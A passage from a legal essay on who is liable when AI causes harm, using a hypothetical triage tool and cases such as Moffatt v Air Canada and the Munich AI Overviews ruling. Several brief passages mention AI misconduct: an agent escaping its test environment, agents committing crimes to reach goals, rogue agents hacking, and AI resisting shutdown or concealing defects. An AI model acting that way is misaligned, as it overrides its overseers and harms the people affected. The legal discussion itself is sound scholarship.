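The ordinary test of factual causation is the "but for" test. Opacity matters more here than it does for breach, because nobody can tell from inspecting the model what would have happened without the breach. The taskforce accepts experiments as evidence, including simulations with different inputs or safeguards, so the expert's reruns in quick and full mode are the kind of proof it has in mind. A&O Shearman explains that if a defendant failed to keep the records, a court may draw inferences against it or treat the patient's evidence more generously, so deleting logs may protect a firm less than it expects.

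Some of the hardest questions about causation concern what people would have done or noticed. To hold the developer liable for failing to warn about quick mode, the patient has to show that a warning would have changed the manager's decision. If the manager was so short of nurses that he would have ignored it, the missing warning made no difference. Similarly, if the nurse signed without looking, the patient has to show that looking would have revealed the heart attack.

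English law relaxes the "but for" test in some cases. Under the principle of "material contribution to damage", which the taskforce added to its final statement, a defendant can be liable for contributing materially to a harm even if its contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution above a threshold.

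As summarised there, the example may not need the special principle. If neither plant could have crossed the threshold alone, the harm would not have happened without either of them, so both pass the ordinary test. Three contributors show the difficulty better. Suppose the triage tool scores urgency from 0 to 100, rates anything below 50 as low, and would have given the patient 80 if everyone had been careful. Three careless acts each take off 20 points:

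- The clinic's manager chose quick mode.
- The developer left a known fault unrepaired.
- An outside contractor installed the tool with a wrong setting.

Any one of these mistakes alone would have left her score at 60, but together they reduced it to 20. If any one of them had been avoided, the score would have been 40, which is still low, so each defendant can truthfully argue that she would have gone home anyway. The material contribution principle could stop all three from escaping liability with this argument. According to Mishcon de Reya, courts already apply it to industrial disease and clinical negligence, and the Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not cover AI.

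A separate exception comes from *Fairchild v. Glenhaven*, in which scientists could not tell which of several exposures to asbestos had caused a cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. The patient probably could not rely on *Fairchild* just because someone had deleted the logs, since the exception dealt with a limit of scientific knowledge rather than missing records.

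APIL, whose members represent injured people, doubted in its response to the draft that courts would be so flexible. A law firm that cannot predict how a judge will treat causation takes a large financial risk by accepting a case, so the patient may not find a lawyer. The taskforce's lead drafter, Matthew Lavy, told the Law Gazette that the gap in causation was more theoretical than real, because courts have found ways to handle difficult cases. He may be right about cases that reach judgment, but that does not help people whose cases never start because no lawyer will take them.

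### Foreseeing the particular error or only its kind

A developer will naturally describe the harm as narrowly as possible, and the patient as broadly as possible. A court could ask whether the developer should have foreseen any of these:

1. The tool would give this patient a low rating on these symptoms and readings.
2. The tool would underrate some heart attacks.
3. Software would hurt somebody.

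A court that required a developer to have foreseen the first would almost never find one liable, because nobody could have foreseen it. If foreseeing the third were enough, liability would have no real limit, since almost anyone could foresee it.

English courts look for something in between, as the House of Lords did in *Jolley v Sutton* in 2000. According to the Law Gazette's case summary, *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, a council had left a rotten boat beside a block of flats for more than two years. Two boys propped it up with a car jack to repair it, but it fell and crushed one of them, who was 14. The Court of Appeal had considered this a different kind of accident from any the council should have expected. The Lords held the council liable because children could foreseeably get hurt playing with the boat, even if nobody would have predicted that they would use a jack. The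 same summary adds that an injury can be foreseeable without being particularly likely.

The taskforce applies the same approach to AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A developer can therefore be liable without having foreseen the particular error. Underrated heart attacks are among the first things that anyone testing a triage tool should look for, so the developer and the clinic would probably fail if they argued that the error was unforeseeable.

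The outcome is less certain if the clinic's software can also manage bookings and cancels an ambulance to clear a backlog. A judge might consider this another triage error, or something that no reasonable developer would have imagined. If the incident was in the news, the next developer to face such a claim would have a weaker defence. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that tests AI agents on hacking tasks can hardly call an escape from the test environment unforeseeable.

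Even the taskforce is less confident about highly autonomous systems. A&O Shearman reports that it acknowledges courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for these systems without developing the law further.

American law is less uniform. Abungu explains that most state courts consider foreseeability at three points. The judge considers it when deciding whether there was a duty, and the jury considers it when deciding whether there was a breach and whether the harm was closely enough connected to that breach (proximate cause). For breach, it is usually enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, a drunk driver who hits a mailbox is as negligent as an equally drunk one who kills two teenagers. For proximate cause, jurors pay closer attention to the actual injury, and an unexpected chain of events can defeat the claim.

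Abungu is most concerned about the duty stage, because a judge who describes the injury in too much detail can find it unforeseeable and end the case before a jury hears it. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from that stage, but most states have not. In one of Abungu's hypothetical cases, a hospital's AI agent wrongly gives a critical heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Abungu thinks the judge should accept that, in general, autonomous agents can foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. The jury would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the death was too remote.

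Abungu justifies this by arguing that developers choose opacity. They could use models that people can read, such as simple decision trees, but prefer complex ones because they perform better, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. But that choice is not necessarily careless. If a readable triage tool missed 5% of heart attacks and an opaque one missed 1%, a careful developer would choose the opaque one. The developer would then have more reason to test what the model does, because they could not read how it reached its answers.

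*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that users cannot instinctively predict AI errors, while developers could discover many of them through testing but have little incentive to do so. One reason may be that a test report can later become evidence against them. Negligence law already partly addresses this, since it covers what a developer should have known as well as what it knew. Rane would go further and have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A developer could rebut that presumption by publishing a full account of how its model behaves, or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative range of real uses.

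### When a careful user relies on a wrong output

In the version of the case where the nurse spends four minutes on the record and finds nothing alarming, he is not negligent. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, expects many such cases, because most AI tools assist human decisions instead of acting alone. Selbst sees several problems for negligence law. Users cannot predict a tool's errors, and they have limited time and attention for checking it. AI also adds security weaknesses to decisions that did not previously involve software, and its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. If nobody can trace an error to a user's carelessness, injured people will regularly lose their claims. VentureBeat reports that Selbst concludes regulators need to step in.

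The argument works better for users than for the organisations that buy or develop the tool. The nurse's care does not excuse a manager who bought the tool without checking it, or a developer who hid its weaknesses. But if the manager and developer were also careful, the patient has no negligence claim. Lavy told the Law Gazette that consultees had raised this as another possible gap.

Ryan Abbott, a law professor in the expert group that the taskforce consulted, has proposed judging the machine's conduct instead. A court would ask whether a reasonable person in the machine's place would have acted as it did. If not, the supplier would be liable. In the patient's case, the court would ask whether a competent triage nurse with the same information would have sent her home. The patient would not need to explain the model or find out how the developer had tested it.

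Abbott wanted to encourage automation. He thinks current American law probably makes suppliers strictly liable for such machines, and he would let them move to this easier standard if they could show that their machine was safer than a reasonable person. In England, where strict liability does not cover pure software, the same test would leave suppliers worse off.

The test also works poorly for errors that people would not make. A tool that misses far fewer heart attacks than nurses do might occasionally miss one because of a misspelled word. It would fail the test for that one error, even though replacing it with a nurse would harm more patients. Conversely, the supplier could escape liability for an error that a reasonable nurse would also have made, even if a cheap check would have revealed it.

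In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) suggest separating the duty to signal a problem from the duty to solve it. A nurse who notices suspiciously low ratings can report them but cannot repair the tool. The developer can repair it, but might not know about the problem until someone reports it. Under this proposal, a nurse who stayed silent could be partly liable for not reporting the problem, but not for leaving it unsolved. If he had reported it, the developer or manager who received the report would have to explain why nothing changed.

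This is a sensible division, because in a long supply chain the people who notice a fault are often not the people who can correct it. But it could also burden the wrong person. A nurse with 20 seconds per patient has no time to write reports, so the clinic should have to provide time and a way to report. Custers and colleagues also consider a stronger rule that would presume everyone involved liable unless they proved they owed no duty of care. They accept that their approach could discourage innovation.

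### Criminal liability

Criminal offences that require intent are a poor fit for most AI errors. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a user who gives an AI agent a lawful goal, which the agent commits a crime to achieve. Under UK law, an accessory to a crime must intend to assist or encourage it. This user had no such intent, and the agent has no guilty mind in the legal sense.

Offences based on recklessness or negligence fit AI errors better than offences based on intent. When Arizona prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide, they did not need to show that she wanted to hit anyone. Krook proposes strict liability for users who take commonly known risks, and offences based on intent for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Under this proposal, developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks.

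In September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses those models. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more reason to combat harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Law360 describes only a proposal, and any bill not passed by the end of Congress's term in early January 2027 will lapse. Because the proposal is aimed at misuse, it might not cover a triage tool that a clinic used for its intended purpose.

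## Treating the AI's act as the act of the organisation that uses it

The clinic's patient loses her negligence claim if everyone took reasonable care, and may lose it if someone was careless but she cannot prove it. Another legal route starts from the question of whose act or statement the AI's output was. If a railway company publishes the wrong departure time, a passenger who misses the train doesn't have to find out whether a tired clerk or a faulty computer caused the error, because the timetable is the company's.

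Lawyers call this step attribution. Once a court attributes an AI's output to an organisation, it applies the rule that would cover the same act or statement if no AI had been involved. The organisation can't then use the excuse that the AI acted by itself, but the injured person may still have to prove fault, because some of these rules require carelessness.

### A wrong answer from an airline's chatbot

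Fault still mattered in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused. Its policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, excluded claims made after travel.

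Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It gave no reason, and the argument would also have excused mistakes by its human staff. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". These words are Rivers's paraphrase, though commentators sometimes quote them as the airline's own. Rivers called the submission "remarkable". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

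That settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt also had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a loss. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Rivers found the airline careless anyway, partly because it could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A court hearing a larger claim might want to know how the airline had tested the chatbot, but the tribunal did not need to examine the model to see that the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.

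Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Two calculations in the decision are each wrong by $10, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so the damages should have been $670.88.

The case has little authority. An employee represented the airline, which relied on its contract terms but did not file a copy of them. Hedley (2024) described the decision as "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reaches a similar result for England. Whittaker reports its view that an organisation will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it held out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf.

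Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise organisations to tell users that a chatbot is an AI, that it may be wrong and that it does not express the organisation's views. Such a notice could make it less reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer, and Moffatt might have lost if Air Canada had put one above the chat window. But a customer-service tool is not much use to customers who have been told not to rely on it. A German court has since used a similar point against Google.

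### False claims in Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24. That search produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results. The summary began with "Yes", linked the publisher to fraud, and included claims that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. Google's system had mixed in information about unrelated companies. The first source in the summary, a warning from a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

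The publisher and a related company complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The companies went to court, and on May 28 LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts, granted most of the injunction they wanted.

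Google mainly argued that it ran a search engine. German courts treat a search engine that lists other people's pages as only indirectly involved in any harm from those pages, so it has to act only after someone tells it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had new wording and a new structure, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Earlier courts had limited search engines' liability because the internet would be unusable without them, but the judges pointed out that people can navigate it with links alone.

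The judges also considered that if Google won, some victims would have no remedy against anyone. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false claims, and Google would have to remove only obvious violations. The court avoided this accountability gap without asking why the model had confused the companies.

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could check the summary by following the links, and knew that they should not trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could discover that it is false. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read a headline without turning to the article inside. The summary could likewise be understood by itself, and it carried no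 warning that it might be unreliable.

The court added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This is the most persuasive part of its answer, because a company that offers answers to save people research cannot easily object when they don't check them. The same reasoning applies to many other AI products.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is an interim injunction, so Google must stop repeating the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, but it does not have to pay damages. German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind. The judges suggested that a duty to check an overview might begin only when someone complains, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this part of the judgment may matter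 more to search companies than whose statement the overview was, since the court expected Google to investigate even violations that were not obvious.

The ruling is not final either. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that Google said it would appeal. The company called the errors "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). There seems to be no decision on the appeal yet.

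Other German courts have ruled both ways. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a convergence among decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, which used different branches of law to hold companies responsible for AI-generated statements. But on June 1 a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial statements, because users understand them as summaries of other websites. This conflicts less directly with the Munich decision than it seems to, since the Berlin case was about trademarks and imitation perfumes, and according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*, the unfair-competition claims failed because the parties were not competitors. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, may first address the issue in the case from Hamm.

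### The defence that California has removed

California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The rule applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm.

Defendants keep every other defence, and they may present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They may also present evidence that other people or organisations were at fault, as AGORA, a database of AI laws, points out. If the clinic were in California, the developer of the triage tool would be in this position:

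| The developer's argument | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| "The tool rated her case by itself, so we are not responsible" | No |
| "A higher rating would not have saved her heart" | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| "No reasonable developer could have foreseen an error of this kind" | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The clinic used a mode that our manual ruled out" | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

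The foreseeability argument, which is permitted, is close to the one the statute bars, because people who call a system autonomous often mean that nobody could have predicted what it would do. A lawyer can present much the same evidence without the word "autonomously", so judges will have to decide when a foreseeability argument is really the barred one.

The prohibition, which Baker Botts describes as narrow, does not make anyone liable. The patient would still have to prove negligence or find another legal basis for her claim. The statute could help her when a jury divides the fault. Defendants can blame other people and organisations, but they probably cannot ask the jury to assign a share to the tool, which could not pay it.

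### If the AI were an employee

Under vicarious liability, a clinic that employs a triage nurse pays if the nurse carelessly sends a patient home, even if the managers chose and supervised the nurse well. It seems odd that the clinic could avoid paying for the same mistake by replacing the nurse with software.

Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to an AI's acts because it normally passes on a liability that somebody else already has. The UK taskforce reasons that an AI is not a legal person and so cannot be liable for anything, which means its user has nothing to be vicariously liable for. An employer is still liable if an employee uses an AI carelessly.

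Non-delegable duties, such as the one an NHS trust owes its patients, partly fill this gap. Mishcon de Reya reports that another of the taskforce's examples is an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that these duties are rare and that the Supreme Court set out their main features in *Woodland v Essex County Council* in 2013. An organisation with such a duty is liable if a contractor doing an essential part of its work negligently injures the person the organisation had to protect. It is also likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

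If the clinic belonged to an NHS trust, the two doctrines would give the patient different results depending on what had gone wrong:

| What went wrong | Vicarious liability | Non-delegable duty |
|---|---|---|
| The manager carelessly chose quick mode | Yes, because the manager is an employee | Yes |
| The developer carelessly left a known fault in the tool | No, because the developer is an independent company | Probably |
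| Everyone took care, but the tool still gave a low rating | No, because no person did wrong | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because *Woodland*, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise it, requires negligence by the contractor. The taskforce refers to a defect in the tool, and a tool can be defective even if its developer took every reasonable precaution. A trust might also argue that buying a tool is different from handing over part of a patient's care. The House of Lords accepted a comparable argument in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* in 1959. A worker had lost an eye because of a hidden defect in a tool that his employer had bought from a reputable supplier, and the employer was not liable. Parliament changed that rule ten years later, but only for employees.

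### Proposals to extend the doctrine

Several proposals would close the gap by treating some AI systems like employees. *Employed Algorithms* (2023), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, proposes making a company liable for an algorithm's harm, as it is for an employee's, if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The clinic clearly benefits from its triage tool. Whether it has substantial control is debatable, because it can choose the mode and switch the tool off but cannot change the model.

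The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Liability* (2026), argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If companies had to pay for mistakes by human writers, lawyers and doctors but not for mistakes by AI, they would have a reason to replace the people even where the AI was worse. This is a strong argument against giving AI a special exemption, but it does not show that a company should pay for every AI error. Employers pay for a human employee's error only when the employee did something legally wrong.

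The distinction can affect whether a clinic chooses nurses or a triage tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that nurses working alone miss 50 of every 1,000 heart attacks, 20 of them through carelessness, and that the tool misses 30. If the clinic pays only for careless human errors but for every error by the tool, it faces 20 claims with nurses and 30 with the tool. It would save money by keeping the nurses, although 20 more patients would be sent home with heart attacks.

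An expert group that advised the European Commission proposed a way round this in 2019. If an organisation uses autonomous technology as it would use a human helper, it should be liable for the technology as it would be for the helper. A court would first judge the technology by the standard for people, much as in Abbott's proposal. Once such technology outperforms people, the court would compare it with similar technology on the market. In that case, the clinic would pay if a comparable tool would have caught the heart attack. An expert could check this by running the patient's case on other tools.

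### Making the AI a legal person

A more radical solution is to make the AI itself a legal person. In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to consider, among other options, eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not a law, and the Commission never proposed such a status. By October 2020, Parliament had decided that legal personality was unnecessary, reasoning that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system.

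The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two lawyers, Diamantis and Thomas Grant, objected in 2017 to making AIs legal persons. They agreed that the law could do this, as it already does with companies, but they worried that people would use such persons to shield themselves. A business could assign its riskiest work to an AI with few assets and let it take the liability. They cited the International Tin Council, a body set up by governments to stabilise tin prices, which ran out of money in 1985. English courts held that its member states did not have to pay its debts, because it was a separate legal person.

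The same could happen to the clinic's patient. If the triage tool were a legal person with £20,000 in its account and she were owed £200,000 for the damage to her heart, £180,000 would go unpaid. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest, but the law could equally require the clinic or the developer to insure, without making the tool a legal person.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a more careful case in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate, so an AI could be sued and sanctioned without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm.

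They compare this agent to a ship. Shipowners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owners don't come forward, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. In the same way, a court might seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

The objection about shielding has much less force here, because there is no known owner to shield. But a ship is valuable and can only be in one place, whereas anyone with a copy of an agent's software can start it again elsewhere. Seizing one copy might therefore stop nothing and raise very little money. The threat of seizure might not deter the agent either. DeBardeleben observes that most deployed AI systems have no lasting interest in their own future, and that giving them one could lead them to resist being shut down or to conceal their defects.

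Leibo and two of his three co-authors work only for Google DeepMind, whose parent company might gain if AI agents could carry liabilities of their own. That is a reason to confine any such status to agents with no identifiable owner, though it doesn't refute their argument. The triage tool has an identifiable deployer and developer, so making the tool a legal person would give the patient nothing she needs.

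### Answering for a model that the deployer cannot inspect

The main objection to attribution is that it makes deployers answer for models they cannot inspect. Google could not raise this objection in Munich because it had built and deployed the system, and the judges relied on the fact that only Google could influence the algorithms. The clinic can't retrain the triage tool or see its test results unless the developer agrees. It could accept all of the Munich court's reasoning and still argue that this reasoning makes the developer responsible.

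One reply is that the clinic controls what the tool is for. DeBardeleben notes that organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it and which risks to accept. The clinic allowed patients to be sent home on a low rating once it was signed. It could have used the ratings only to move urgent patients to the front of the queue, and this woman would then have waited longer but still seen a clinician. The clinic did not need to understand the model to see the difference between these two uses. Employers cannot read their employees' minds either, and they manage the risk by testing them and limiting what new staff may do alone.

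The other reply is that deployers can bargain with developers for test results, warnings about known faults or a contract that passes losses on to the developer. Whittaker reports that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability within a supply chain, but adds that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue. An airline or a large NHS trust can refuse to buy until the developer agrees to its terms, but a walk-in clinic with four nurses probably has to accept the standard licence or go without the tool.

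The bargaining reply is therefore weak for small deployers, but the reply about choosing the task still applies to them. The loss would otherwise fall on the patient, who could not inspect the model, choose its task or negotiate the licence, and who may not have known that the clinic used a model. The clinic was better placed than she was to prevent the harm. The developer was often better placed than the clinic, which is a reason to let her claim against the developer directly as well.

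## Holding the maker liable without proof of fault

If the clinic's patient sues the developer for negligence, she has to prove what happened inside a company she has never dealt with. Strict liability removes part of that burden, because she no longer has to prove that anyone there was careless. It also shifts the loss to the developer, which can spread it over many customers, and it may change how carefully firms behave when their products are opaque.

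### What a firm does when nobody can prove carelessness

Suppose a product has a 2% chance of causing a €1,000,000 loss, which is an expected loss of €20,000. A precaution costing €6,000 would halve that chance and save an expected €10,000. The precaution is worth taking, and a court that knew these figures would probably call a firm careless for leaving it out.

But suppose the test results are secret and the logs are incomplete, so that an injured person can prove breach only one time in five. The firm's expected costs are then:

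| Legal rule | Skip the precaution | Take the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 1/5 × €20,000 = €4,000 | €6,000 |
| Strict liability | €20,000 | €6,000 + €10,000 = €16,000 |

Under negligence, the firm saves €2,000 by skipping the precaution. Under strict liability, it saves €4,000 by taking it.

The example assumes that the firm knows the odds, cares only about money and can afford to pay. It also assumes that every injured person sues and recovers the whole loss, and that no court finds a careful firm negligent by mistake. The most doubtful assumption where AI is involved is that the injured person can always prove causation. If she could prove it only half the time, strict liability would cost the firm €10,000 without the precaution and €6,000 + €5,000 = €11,000 with it, so the firm would skip the precaution. With these figures, strict liability leads the firm to take the precaution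 only if the chance of proving causation is above 60%.

A negligence rule can give a firm enough incentive to take the precaution at a lower chance of proof, because a firm that takes it escapes liability altogether instead of halving it. The chance of proving both breach and causation only has to exceed €6,000 / €20,000, or 30%. Strict liability is therefore the better incentive when carelessness is hard to prove and causation is fairly easy. This could be true of a triage tool that an expert can rerun, but neither rule works well if the old version and the logs are gone.

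Better evidence would be another solution. If a disclosure order raised the chance of proving breach from one in five to one in two, the firm would take the precaution, because skipping it would have an expected cost of €10,000 under negligence. The European Union tried both remedies but has kept only one.

### A product, a maker and an injury

The European Parliament and Council's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software. So suppose the clinic is in Germany and the developer released its triage tool there in January 2027.

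The tool is a product because the definition includes software. The recitals, which explain the articles, add that this holds whether the software runs on the clinic's computer or in the cloud. The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the CJEU drew a similar distinction under the old directive when it held that bad advice in a column, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, did not make the newspaper a defective product.

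The developer might argue that a rating is only information too, but this seems weak because the recitals name AI systems as products and the rating results from running one. A general chatbot that tells someone to sleep off chest pain is a harder case, since its advice looks more like the newspaper's.

The developer is the manufacturer. If it built the tool on another firm's model and that model was defective, the patient can claim against both firms. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative. If none of the responsible parties in the EU can be identified, she can ask a distributor to name one of them or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month of her request.

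Using the tool does not by itself make the clinic a manufacturer. The clinic could become one by putting its own name on the tool, or by substantially modifying it outside the developer's control and then putting it into service. Retraining the model on its own patients' data might count as a substantial modification, but choosing quick mode probably would not, because the developer supplied that option. Claims against the clinic and the nurse therefore still fall under German contract and negligence law, which the Directive does not change.

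The patient's heart damage is a personal injury, so she can recover her medical costs and lost income. Compensation for pain depends on national law. The German bill allowed it, according to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026).

Many AI errors cause no damage that the Directive covers. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and pure economic loss (lost money without an injury or damaged property) do not qualify by themselves. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

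Jake Moffatt, who overpaid for his flights because of Air Canada's chatbot, would have had no claim under these rules because his loss was purely financial. William Baude would have had none for his lecture notes, which were professional data and which he restored from a backup. The Munich publisher and Hugging Face could not have claimed because they are companies. The rules suit the clinic's patient and Elaine Herzberg's family better than almost anyone else harmed in these cases.

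### When a missed heart attack is a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the individual patient expected. It must also consider the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning, and the needs of the people it is meant for.

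If the manager chose quick mode, the developer will say that the clinic ignored the manual. But foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The developer built quick mode and left it on the menu, so it could expect a busy clinic to switch it on. A warning in the manual would not necessarily protect the developer, since the European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

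The version where everyone took care is harder, because the tool missed fewer heart attacks than nurses do and the Directive sets no acceptable error rate. The patient can point out that courts must consider whether a product designed to prevent damage failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm stays silent in a fire. The developer can reply that its tool sorts a queue and that nobody is entitled to expect perfect triage from a nurse or a machine. If the court agrees with the developer, the patient loses, as she would in a negligence claim.

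Liability under the Directive is therefore less strict than in the €20,000 example, where the firm paid for every loss. The court ignores how carefully the developer worked but still has to judge whether the product was safe enough. With AI, that may often mean arguing about error rates, and the law gives little guidance on what to compare them with. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so the patient cannot win just by showing that a rival tool would have caught her heart attack.

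A court may treat a product with an especially high risk of harming people, such as a life-sustaining medical device, as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a software version are normally identical, so if courts apply this idea to triage tools, one patient's successful claim could help others who used the same version.

### Getting the evidence or doing without it

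Article 9 gives the patient access to much of the information she lacked. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include quick mode's test results and complaints from other clinics. Trade secrecy alone no longer justifies withholding evidence, because the court can restrict who sees it. The court can also require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the developer may have to compile new documents.

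The order applies only to evidence that a defendant has, and only after proceedings have begun. If she sues only the developer, her access to the clinic's logs depends on national rules.

She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But Article 10 requires courts to presume some of this in certain circumstances:

| What the court presumes | When it must do so | At the clinic |
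|---|---|---|
| A defect | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | It withholds the results for quick mode |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The tool lacks logging that the law requires |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The tool freezes and gives every patient the same rating |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The tool underrates heart attacks, and her heart attack went untreated |
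| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and she shows that what she cannot prove is likely | She cannot explain how the model weighed her symptoms |

The last presumption deals most directly with black-box models. The recitals mention machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as sources of excessive difficulty in proving a claim. The patient has to argue that proof is too difficult, but she does not have to prove the difficulty, which would often require her to explain the model.

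"Likely" is a lower standard than many courts usually apply. The earlier calculation, based on the reruns and her chance of timely treatment, gave a probability of at least 60% that full mode would have saved her heart. German courts normally expect a judge to be practically certain of a disputed fact, so 60% might fail as ordinary proof but still be enough for the presumption. The developer could argue that an expert who can run the tool 2,000 times faces no excessive difficulty. She could reply that the reruns give only a rate, and that no available test can raise the probability to near-certainty.

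The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that her symptoms were so unusual that full mode would also have rated them low, or that treatment would have come too late. The presumptions shift the burden of proof to the party that has the model, the old versions and the engineers, which is sensible if courts do not make rebuttal too easy.

### What the developer can say in its defence

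Even if the tool was defective, the developer is not liable if it proves one of several defences, three of which are likely to matter for AI.

The manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence works for a kettle that a shop damaged, but not when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. The maker of Matthias's learning elevator argued that the machine had changed its own settings after installation. That argument fails under the recitals, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when the behaviour causes harm.

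A manufacturer may also raise the development-risk defence, which applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the firm itself knew. An AI developer may claim that nobody can read a black-box model, but this does not establish the defence if testing could have revealed the defect. Testing the tool on old records of heart attacks would have revealed how often it underrated them. The defence is more plausible for a failure that no existing test could have revealed.

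A defendant can also argue that its component became defective only because of the finished product's design or the instructions of the firm that built the product. The supplier of a general-purpose model could use this defence if the triage company had told the model to answer without an assessment.

The listed defences do not include blaming the nurse. Another person's act or omission does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient, although the patient's own fault may. A contract cannot limit or exclude that liability either, though a clause like the one in HeartWise's licence, which left final medical decisions to doctors, might still be evidence of how the developer meant clinics to use the program.

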